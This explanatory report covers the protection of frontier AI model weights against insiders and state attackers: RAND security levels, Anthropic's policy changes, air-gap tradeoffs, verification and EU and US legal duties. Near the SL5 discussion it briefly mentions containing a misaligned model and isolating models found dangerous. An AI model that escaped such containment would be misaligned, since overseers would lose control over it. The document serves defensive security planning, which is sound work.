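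Another participant pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that none of its employees can read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in the design. The critic answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have often defeated such protections. Thiergart and colleagues partly support the critic, noting that the security designs of commercial AI chips do not cover physical attacks. Amazon's design is good evidence of protection against an ordinary employee, but much weaker evidence of protection against a team that can open the machines with an executive's help.

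Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals and rules for publishing risk reports, with the ASLs covered in an appendix. Anthropic does not claim protection against sophisticated insiders in its latest risk report, so the definition of an insider still matters. Other customers can avoid the same argument by listing the provider's staff as a separate group of possible attackers.

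### A frontier laboratory

A laboratory training a trillion-parameter model on 16,000 GPUs should expect to attract the attention of state attackers. It needs SL3 as soon as possible and SL4 for its best models, and it has to decide early whether it may ever want SL5.

| When | Actions, in order |
| --- | --- |
| First month | List every copy of the weights and delete spare ones; remove every internet route from training and sandboxes, including name lookup; let on-call staff cut egress and stop evaluations; reduce the number of people who can read the weights |
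| First year | Set one combined outbound limit; give each job its own identity; move signing keys into a service that never releases them; build an enclave from reserved GPU nodes; have outsiders try to steal dummy weights; begin work on sites, chips and staff vetting for SL5 |
| Later | Enforce the outbound limit in hardware; encrypt data in use across servers; move the most dangerous models to an isolated network |

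Reducing access costs little money but is contentious. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure if more than a few dozen people can reach them, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. If each authorised person has a one in 1,000 chance each year of stealing the weights or losing control of their account to a thief, the chance of at least one such event is 39 percent a year with 500 people and 3 percent with 30. To ease the conflict, RAND suggests letting most researchers use a model through software that cannot copy it.

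### Whether SL5 is feasible

RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that it would probably require help from national security agencies. Its SL5 benchmark exempts weights in production use from complete isolation, because companies had no way to serve customers from an isolated network.

The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. This is possible only if the slow work is already finished, so the first draft of its standard concentrates on tasks that take years, such as obtaining suitable chips and constructing buildings to the standard that US intelligence agencies use for secret work. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that can keep their memory private even from the server they sit in, while NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for this. Customers can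 influence such a design only while the supplier is still working on it. According to MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one of the draft's contributors, the task force is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier laboratories.

Thiergart and colleagues leave three large questions open: whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect hidden attacks in incoming data, and whether several encryption devices in a row could protect a long-distance link against a state. Training across several sites may depend on the answer to the last. Their draft contains no measures aimed specifically at a misaligned model, although many of its defences against states would help contain one.

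The main objection to SL5 is that air gaps would slow research. Staff on the isolated network could not look things up online, install a new library or work from home, and every transfer would need approval. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' highest level of measures for protecting secret methods includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. If only one laboratory accepted such rules, it might lose researchers to its competitors and fall behind them. Some in the field share the concern, including Anthropic, which doubted that isolation was feasible within a year or two.

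One reply is that preparing for SL5 does not require anyone to work under it yet. Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that developing the tools would not in itself slow AI progress. He proposes small pilot sites that would run models but not pretrain them. These sites could also house a model found to be dangerous after training. Full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars, and Nevo wants the government to own them. He expects companies to underinvest without outside pressure, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and fear falling behind if they act alone.

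A second reply is that Thiergart and colleagues expect AI systems to do a growing share of research inside the laboratory, and a model that runs experiments on internal machines needs fewer outside connections than a team of people. This is plausible but still a forecast. Nobody has published a measurement of how much an air gap slows a frontier laboratory. Anthropic has built prototypes to find out, and they are probably the best chance of getting that measurement.

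There is a strong case for starting the slow work now, because SL5 stops being an option without it. But if a laboratory keeps SL5 as an option and waits until a model proves dangerous, the weights stay exposed during six months of preparation, about as long as open-weight models currently take to catch up on cyber tasks. The laboratory therefore has to decide before the training run. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's description of the project, states that on the current path AI will likely be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

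### What outsiders can verify

Anyone can read a laboratory's published policy, compare it with earlier versions and check whether promised reports appear. Anthropic makes the comparison fairly easy by publishing marked-up changes. Outsiders can also learn from incidents that become public.

The public cannot check how fast data can leave a laboratory's enclaves, how many people can read the weights or whether a cloud provider applies the same controls. It also cannot tell whether a laboratory that reports no theft has prevented one or failed to notice it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the company's roadmap and risk reports valuable for transparency, but says they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Outside reviewers can see more, and since April 2026 Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to request an external review of a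 risk report and approve the reviewers. The public still depends on what the reviewers are allowed to publish.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care, and set out four options for AI. Binding government standards would let the government inspect laboratories and independently test their defences by attacking them, but would cost industry the most. Conditions on federal contracts and an industry certificate would both rely on outside auditors and cover only companies that chose to take part. Voluntary cooperation would cost companies the least but provide the least verification. Only binding standards seem adequate against states, because a company can pass a scheduled audit and still be breached by an attacker that no commercial tester can imitate. Such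 standards would need new legislation in the United States.

### Legal duties

The EU has the most specific rules. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

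Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models on the EU market (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least non-state outsiders and insiders. The chapter's measures include a register of every place that holds unreleased weights, encryption in storage and transit, and independent security reviews, but a company may substitute others that achieve the same goals. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. A smaller developer could adapt METR's (2025) sample company framework, which is based mainly on this chapter.

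California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering, and to follow what they publish. It sets no minimum level of security. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to impose similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so operators should check whether both laws still apply.

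None of these laws requires a particular RAND level, and probably none of them covers the university in the first case. The company renting GPUs may have duties under privacy law or its customers' contracts, and these can impose stricter requirements for its training data than any AI law does for its model weights.
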